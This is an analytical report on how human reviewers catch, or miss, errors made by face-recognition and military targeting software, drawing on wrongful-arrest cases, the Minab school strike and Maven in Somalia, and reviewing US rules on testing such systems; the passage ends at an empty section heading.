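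*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes tasks closer to police work. Participants compared a criminal's face with three candidates, none of whom was the criminal. In one task, each candidate had a similarity score that the experimenters had assigned at random. Participants thought the candidates with high scores looked more like the criminal, and 74 per cent identified one of the three as the criminal. In another task, randomly assigned background information replaced the scores. Participants thought candidates who had supposedly committed similar crimes before looked more like the criminal, and 57 per cent picked an innocent person. Some participants would have picked someone even if they had seen no scores or background information, so these percentages don't measure the effect of the bias alone.

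### Why large databases return convincing mistakes

Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like the man in a shop's security video to fool a witness. Detectives who find a suspect through other evidence will almost never encounter one of these lookalikes. But a database of 20 million faces would contain about 20 of them, and they would appear at the top of the search results.

A witness who picks a suspect out of a lineup adds little evidence if the suspect is an innocent lookalike found by a database search. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the lineup, and an ordinary innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time. A detective who thought the suspect was 50 per cent likely to be guilty should raise that to 92 per cent after a pick. But if witnesses pick a lookalike from a database 40 per cent of the time, the detective should raise it only to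 60 per cent.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) used booking photographs of Black men to test whether people catch a face search's mistakes. They searched databases of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images for the person who looked most like a culprit but was not him. They put each of these lookalikes in a lineup with the same five "fillers", people known to be innocent. Participants who had memorised the culprit's face chose the innocent suspect more often when he came from a larger database, and were more confident in the mistake.

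Part of the reason is that the fillers were less similar to the culprit, ranking 21st to 25th in the database of 5,000, whereas the innocent suspect was always the top match. Detectives could choose more similar fillers, but that makes it harder for witnesses to recognise the real culprit when he is in the lineup. Police databases range from tens of millions of images to more than 70 billion, so their closest innocent matches should look more like the culprit than any in the experiment did.

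Trained examiners struggle too. In a study that Argueta and colleagues cite, professionals found the right person about 70 per cent of the time among the eight closest images from a database of over a million. In another study, newer and more accurate software made the examiner's task harder, because the wrong candidates on its lists looked more like the person being sought.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of strangers whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The algorithms' thresholds ranged from one false match per 1,000 comparisons to one per million. The reviewers caught some of the errors, but a smaller share at the stricter settings. A police force that raises its threshold will therefore have fewer false matches, but its officers will catch a smaller share of them.

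Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others. This result is less certain because each algorithm supplied only three false matches per setting, so a few unusually similar faces could explain the differences. The reviewers did not know the algorithm's decision, so automation bias would add to the errors they made.

### From a false match to an arrest

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a shop. The Michigan State Police had run a poor image from the shop's security video through their facial recognition software, which returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose Williams, who was ranked ninth, so the examiner did not simply defer to the software. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a lineup, where a witness who had seen the video but not the theft picked him out. The examiner and the witness were both judging resemblance to the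 same blurred figure, and neither added any evidence of where Williams had been.

Software matched footage of a carjacking suspect to an old booking photograph of Porcha Woodruff. The police put an old driving licence picture of her in a lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim, who had seen the criminal in person, chose it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime. The victim's description had not mentioned a pregnancy, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the woman in the footage was not pregnant. Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention before prosecutors dropped the case.

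A judge who signs an arrest warrant is another reviewer, but usually sees only what the officer includes in the application. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* describes the complaint of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the complaint, software had listed him as a possible match to grainy footage, and the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification. The officer allegedly left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application and never considered that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer.

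British police made the same kind of mistake in January 2026, when they arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary after face recognition software wrongly flagged him.

The number of known cases in the United States has grown quickly. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, knew of seven wrongful arrests in 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026. According to Ojo's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, the ACLU's list had reached 14 by April, and police had put at least seven of those people in lineups because software had flagged them. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16 by September. The March and April figures probably differ because they come from separate lists, not because there were five new arrests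 in a month.

None of these counts gives an error rate. A mistaken arrest becomes known only if someone discovers both that it was wrong and that software led to it. Nate Freed-Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. If the 16 known mistakes nationwide were the only ones, they would be a very small share of the arrests made with the help of face recognition, since New York police alone made 2,878 in their first five years of using it.

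### The Patriot shootings and other military cases

A military reviewer may have only seconds to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn trace both shootings partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People also contributed, because they usually relied on the automatic settings.

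The British inquiry into the first shooting found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

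Ignoring a correct identification can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

There is less evidence about people who review the output of recent targeting software. The speed of the officer who described accepting Maven's detections in quick succession does not show that he checked them badly, because an experienced officer can recognise an obvious tank in a second. Judging how well he checked would require knowing how many wrong detections he accepted. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine 267 possible targets on its busiest day, or about one every five and a half minutes. That does not show how long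 each check took, because several people may have worked at once and the total leaves out the detections they rejected.

The reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's names are also in dispute. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by the *Washington Post* and think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. They attribute the army's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If those levels allow weak evidence, a careful reviewer who follows them will still approve wrong targets. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

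### When review works

Defenders of human review attribute these failures to reviewers' working conditions. They argue that review works if reviewers have enough time, evidence that did not come from the software, and the authority to refuse. The best example is a match that two American police departments handled differently.

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a series of bank thefts. A search with Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition service, pointed to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo's police used the match to obtain a warrant, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that no witness or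 record connected her to the thefts. The lawsuit gives only her side, but Fargo's police and city government acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026.

Both departments had the same software result, but West Fargo wanted a different kind of evidence, which could explain the difference even if its reviewers were no better at comparing faces. Suppose a face comparison misses half of all false matches and a check of bank or travel records misses a tenth. Together they will miss only one in twenty if the misses are unrelated, which they probably are, since resembling a thief doesn't affect where someone used a bank card. But a second person who looks at the same two photographs will often be fooled by the same resemblance.

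Human review can fail when officers disbelieve evidence that contradicts a match. In 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its software had recognised Jason Killinger as a man it had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer phoned his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The officer suggested that Killinger might be conspiring with someone at the licensing department, but later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

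Written rules did not prevent a similar arrest in Florence, Kentucky. Police policy there treats a face recognition match only as a lead, according to the complaint of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's conclusion. The threat of personal liability gives officers a reason not to act on a weak match.

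Laboratory evidence also favours independent judgements. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites a study in which combining the ratings of one trained facial examiner with those of an algorithm produced perfect accuracy. The study combined two separate opinions, whereas in most police forces and armies the reviewer already knows the software's answer when an alert arrives. A police force could come closer to the study's method by having examiners record their own opinion before they see the software's score, though few patrol officers have an examiner's training.

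Giving reviewers more time with the same pictures may not help much. Argueta and colleagues mention an experiment in which examiners' faster judgements were more accurate, perhaps because easy cases take less time. Extra time is most useful when a reviewer uses it to find other evidence, but then each reviewer can check fewer outputs. In an eight-hour shift, one person can make 1,440 checks of 20 seconds or 16 checks of half an hour. An army that insists on the longer check must hire many more reviewers or lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

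Armies and police forces could measure the share of errors that reviewers miss by adding known errors to the results they check, much as airports test X-ray screeners with fake images of weapons. If reviewers accepted 30 of 100 planted errors, the true share would probably be between 22 and 40 per cent. For this estimate to be reliable, the planted errors would have to be as convincing as the software's own, and the reviewers would have to be as busy as usual.

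## Whether civilian harm has fallen where these systems are used

The number of civilians killed depends on how many mistakes soldiers make, how many strikes recognition software makes possible, and how many people die when a strike hits its intended target. Supporters of the software expect it to spare civilians because soldiers who see more should make fewer mistakes.

### More strikes at a lower error rate

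Let S be the number of strikes and e the share that hit the wrong target. Let w be the average number of civilians killed when the target is wrong, and c the average when it is right. Then

civilian deaths = S × (e × w + (1 − e) × c).

Here is an invented army for which w is 4 and c is 0.5:

| | Strikes | Share on wrong targets | Strikes on wrong targets | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 100 | 10% | 10 | 85 |
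| With it, same number of strikes | 100 | 5% | 5 | about 68 |
| With it, three times the strikes | 300 | 5% | 15 | about 203 |
| Perfect recognition, three times the strikes | 300 | 0% | 0 | 150 |

In the third row, the software has halved the error rate and cut deaths per strike by a fifth, yet civilian deaths have more than doubled. An army that triples its strikes has to cut its error rate to a third of its previous level to keep the number of wrongful strikes from rising. Cutting the error rate may get harder as the target list grows, if analysts add the targets they are surest of first.

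The last row shows that accurate target recognition does not always prevent civilian deaths. In April 2025, American strikes on the port of Ras Isa in Yemen killed 80 civilians by the US military's own count, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Most of the dead worked at the port, so even software that identified ports perfectly would not have prevented their deaths.

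Supporters of these systems can argue that total civilian harm is also a poor measure, because extra strikes might shorten a war or replace artillery that would have killed more people. This is possible, but testing it would require comparing whole campaigns with similar aims, and there are seldom two such campaigns to compare.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives a death toll of 168. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers were killed, according to Stewart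 and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

Much of the background is public. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base, apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Archived copies of the school's website show that the school was next to the compound. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the site was on an active cruise missile base. A working base might well be a lawful target, but being next to one would not make the school a lawful target.

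The account of how the school got on the target list comes mostly from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They said the military had identified the site as a military compound years earlier and never corrected the entry. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged comments about them, but the system the analyst used was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting.

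In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said this left less time to finalise targets. The school site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into the Maven Smart System with the other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing such lists, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

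The officials said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

The size of a target list matters even if few entries are badly out of date. If one entry in 200 is, a list of 1,000 targets will contain about five of them, while a list of 100 has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one.

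### Rival explanations of the strike

Less than three weeks after the attack, Albergotti (2026) instead emphasized human error in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. In their account, the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades. Analysts missed the changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database. Other people would have reviewed the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

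Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because software could have examined the images more closely or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The two accounts conflict less than Albergotti's headline suggests. Both blame old intelligence compiled by people, and neither claims that a model misidentified the school as a barracks. They differ on whether having Maven made people check less carefully. The officials from the inquiry were better placed to know and spoke months later. But they are unnamed, said they could share only limited information, and the published account does not indicate how many staff trusted Maven in this way. If they are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff relied on a check that nobody has shown the software performed.

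A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract's terms.

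A person familiar with the work said that since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software can help with this kind of mistake. It also suggests that Maven lacked an adequate check of this kind in February. There is no public data on how often the new flags are correct.

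According to the Los Angeles Times, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found that the US had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and judged this failure worse than negligence. That conclusion does not depend on how blame is divided between people and software. The mission also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians. President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American, although Reuters had reported in March that an initial military inquiry pointed to US forces.

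The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials involved said it had been nearly complete for several months. In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version within a week. A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was still going on. As of November 2026, there was no sign that the report had been released. Until it appears, claims about what staff expected of Maven will rest on unnamed sources.

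### Fewer people to check targets and count the dead

The Pentagon built up its civilian-protection staff after the Kabul strike of 2021. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its plan and partly completed the other four. The programme already had problems, including slow hiring and poor guidance from the committee in charge. Then two senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing much of it. By April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision, but staff had left and funding for parts of the programme had stopped.

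The department's main centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Cooper has said that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. If checking a target for civilians takes an hour, ten people working eight-hour days would need 12.5 days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 125. The smaller team could not have reviewed the first day's targets in the time available, although the larger one might have struggled too.

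Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the DoD Inspector General that the cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They also warned that hitting misidentified targets wastes munitions. The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the recommendations but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal obligations.

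The centre used the Maven Smart System to develop a tool that gives field commands a fuller picture of where civilians are. A defence official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection". In an Army exercise, a separate AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent. This is a large gain if the assessments are as good as before, which the figure does not measure.

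The cuts also make it harder to find out whether harm has fallen, because a drop in the official number of incidents could reflect either less harm or fewer people looking for it. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian-harm incidents that had been on track to enter use in October 2025. In May 2026, Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties from local reports and other public sources, had recorded hundreds of incidents there.

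The 2025 US campaign in Yemen is an example of what official counts can leave out. The US military acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in three incidents during the seven-week campaign, while Airwars found at least 224 in at least 30 incidents. The official count has about two-thirds as many deaths but only a tenth as many incidents, apparently because the military acknowledged the two largest incidents and few of the others. An estimate of how often strikes harm civilians would be far too low if it used the official count.

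### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to test Maven's effect on civilians concerns Somalia. Namir Shabibi, an investigative journalist, compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after December 2017, when the software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. He published the analysis as Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and with Airwars as *Maven's dawn*. The figures, as relayed by the news site Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), are:

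| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

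The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The share that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but a gap that wide would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed. The true change could be anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17.

The underlying counts are uncertain too. Airwars gathers and assesses local reports of harm. Its page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. Yet the minimum figures for Shabibi's two periods add up to 104 for only four years, so his analysis seems to include strikes that are less certain to have been American, or reports that Airwars rates as weaker. Official figures are no more reliable. In early 2020, the US military's Africa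 Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars counted between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

Changes in record-keeping could also have affected the comparison. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, when Airwars took over. Airwars's nine-month review of the whole period should have reduced any difference, but monitors who follow a strike as it happens may find reports that are no longer available two years later.

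The biggest difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, and Shabibi acknowledges that factors other than AI contributed.

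The rules were loosened before Maven arrived, so the "before" period contains some months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the months after Maven's arrival would hold the rules roughly constant. There would be few strikes to compare, but if harm per strike had already risen in the spring of 2017, Maven could not have caused that rise.

In later years, the number of strikes varied more with who was president than with whether the military had the software. Common Dreams reports 48 strikes in Somalia over Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 over Joe Biden's four years, although the Pentagon had Maven throughout Biden's term. After Trump returned to office, the US launched at least 104 in the first 11 months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Software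 may make a high rate of strikes easier to sustain, but commanders still decide whether to order them.

Maven may also have had little effect on the strikes of 2018 and 2019, because analysts in Somalia soon gave up on the first version. The first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent, though those figures may not apply to Somalia, since thousands of hours of the training footage came from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. If the software was not used in most strikes in the second period, the comparison can show little about its effect.

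Shabibi is therefore right that there is no evidence from Somalia that Maven reduced harm, though there is also no evidence that it increased harm. A Palantir spokesperson told him that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply quoted in Bot Mutiny gives no figures.

### The vehicle near Barisha

One of the few publicly known Maven detections came in October 2019, when US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

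According to Shabibi, a man named Barakat, who was in the vehicle, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home after a day's work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

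A tester would count the vehicle as a correct detection whoever was inside it. If the men were a threat, the software may have protected the soldiers at the compound. If Barakat's account is true, two farm workers died because the software found a vehicle that people had overlooked and a commander then misjudged it. Finding more vehicles can increase harm if soldiers don't get better at judging who is in them. If they mistake one harmless vehicle in 20 for a threat, noticing 90 harmless vehicles instead of 50 raises the expected number of mistakes from 2.5 to 4.5.

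Soldiers were about to carry out a planned strike when Maven detected the farmer, and they treated the detection as a reason not to fire, whereas near Barisha the detection led them to fire.

### What records would settle the question

Researchers could test whether software saves civilians by linking a record of how AI contributed to each strike to a finding on who died. The record would have to distinguish targets the software proposed from those it merely displayed on a map, since a description such as "used Maven" covers both. It should also include the software's version, its output and what reviewers did with that output. Ideally, the people investigating casualties would not know whether software had been involved.

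A record of which strikes used the software would make a change in civilian harm far easier to detect than a comparison of two periods would. Suppose that 14 per cent of strikes harm civilians without the software, that the software halves this to 7 per cent, and that it is used in one strike in five. The share for all strikes then falls only to 12.6 per cent, and a before-and-after comparison would need about 9,000 strikes in each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. Comparing strikes with and without the software would need only about 300 of each for the same chance of detecting the difference.

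Comparing strikes made with and without the software would be misleading if commanders used it mostly for hurried strikes on moving vehicles, which are riskier anyway. Researchers would have to compare strikes on similar targets under the same rules. An army could make this easier by rolling out a new version to its units in random order. In Gaza, according to Israeli officers, the army adopted Lavender's lists while also accepting more civilian deaths per strike, so nobody can tell from the death toll how much each change contributed.

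Records used to assess civilian harm should include strikes that commanders called off and their reasons for doing so. Casualty databases don't include civilians who survived because a system detected them, so counting only deaths would miss the benefit that supporters claim.

Some casualty findings exist, but the link to the software is missing. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes an investigation in which the Pentagon acknowledged that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child. Shabibi writes that the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, while a military spokesperson told Airwars that there was no way of knowing whether AI had played a part in another strike. An inspector with the right clearance could analyse the numbers now and publish the totals if they are only classified, but the analysis can cover only future strikes if nobody kept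 records.

Comparing strikes with and without Maven will also become harder as the Pentagon makes it part of nearly all targeting, leaving few strikes without it. Researchers would then have to compare versions of Maven or its individual functions. Palantir's new check for stale intelligence is a good candidate. The Pentagon could count how many of the entries the check flags prove to be wrong, have analysts examine a random sample of those it passes, and run it on the Minab file as that file stood on 27 February.

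## What military rules require on testing and reporting errors

None of the main rules on military target recognition sets a maximum error rate, so armed forces decide how many mistakes are acceptable. The Pentagon requires realistic tests of weapons that choose their own targets. The law of war requires states to review new weapons and requires commanders to check what they attack. None of these rules requires armed forces to publish the results.

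| Rule | Who measures error | In what conditions | Against what limit | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The military services, to standards set inside the Pentagon | Realistic ones, with enemy countermeasures | "Acceptable levels", without a figure | Officials in the department |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | The state that wants the weapon | Not specified | Whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use | Whoever the state chooses |
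| Feasible precautions in attack | Nobody, though commanders must verify each target | Those of the attack | What is practically possible | Usually only the armed force |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, if the system is exclusively military | None | None | Nobody |

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed testing rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, which bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

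Both kinds of weapon must be tested under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The service that owns the weapon must then watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. In principle, this responds to engineers' concerns about distribution shift.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. They need new approval if their algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, so moving an autonomous drone from desert to jungle could require another review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

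The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that testers have minimised the probability of failure. It defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The Pentagon's research chief must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none.

A numerical limit would take many trials to enforce. If the limit were one wrong target in 100 engagements, testers would need about 300 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon met it, or about 475 trials with one error. A limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free trials. If the one-in-100 limit had to hold separately in each of the 80 combinations of terrain, weather and viewing angle in the test plan described earlier, testers would need about 24,000 error-free trials in total.

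There is also a good argument against using one figure for every weapon. A false alarm rate that is acceptable for a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles would be unacceptable for a drone hunting vehicles in a town, and the directive ties the standard of testing to the likely consequences of a mistake. But officials could still write down a limit for each weapon before its tests begin, and the directive does not require it. If they decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, they can pass almost any weapon.

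The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The strike on the school in Minab may fall outside this definition because, by most accounts, commanders intended to hit the site but were wrong about what it was. The strike would also have counted as a success in a test of the missile alone.

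### Whether the directive covers Maven

The directive does not name the Maven Smart System, and it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. What the Pentagon must do therefore depends on how it classifies the software:

| Classification | Tests under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes, apart from some supervised defensive systems and non-lethal ones |
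| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Software that is not a weapon system | No | No |

Maven could belong in the middle row because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers identifying potential targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking the selected ones, which is much of what Maven does. But Maven doesn't fire anything, which is a reason to put it in the bottom row. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon and the related equipment it needs, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that includes targeting software.

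CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software linking sensors to weapons should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the current definitions classify AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. Even if the Pentagon accepted that Maven belongs in the middle row, the software would need realistic testing but not senior review.

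A weapon can also change category without any change to its software. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission under supervision, although in practice operators have decided on each engagement. A new standing order could immediately end that practice. The senior review should then apply, if someone recognises the new order as a change of category.

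The boundary is blurred in combat too. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets. A tester would need to know, because error rates differ between finding a formation at known coordinates and picking out its tanks in an area with other vehicles.

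The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public. The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers did not intend, but it gives no number for either.

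The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a smaller human role in future systems, in which AI would start an action and a person would monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

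### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, and the treaty does not require an outside tester or a public report. The United States never joined the treaty, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

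Error rates matter to these reviews because the law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A drone that mistakes half the buses it sees for tanks might be unlawful in a city but lawful in an empty desert. Lawyers can make that judgement only if engineers have measured the drone's error rate in both places. Neither the treaty nor the directive sets an error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate.

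"Means or method of warfare" is a wider phrase than "weapon system", so Article 36 may apply to targeting software that the American directive leaves out. Retraining is a harder problem because engineers can retrain a model like Maven's overnight, and the new version can make mistakes that the reviewed one did not. Reviewing every version would remove much of the benefit of quick updates, but if lawyers review only the first, their opinion will soon apply to software no longer in use. To avoid both problems, a state could have its lawyers approve a fixed set of tests and the minimum numerical scores that each new version must reach.

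The Pentagon has been shortening its reviews, at least for weapons that stop drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of these weapons, starting when reviewers have the information they need. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

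Hegseth argues that delay is also dangerous, since soldiers without a counter-drone weapon may die while its paperwork is under review. Counter-drone weapons also target machines, which makes many of the legal questions easier. The rule on repeated reviews is riskier, because officials may not know that a change is material until someone tests for it. The US Air Force's missile detector was right only about a quarter of the time after what an article called a subtle tweak.

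### The duty to check each target

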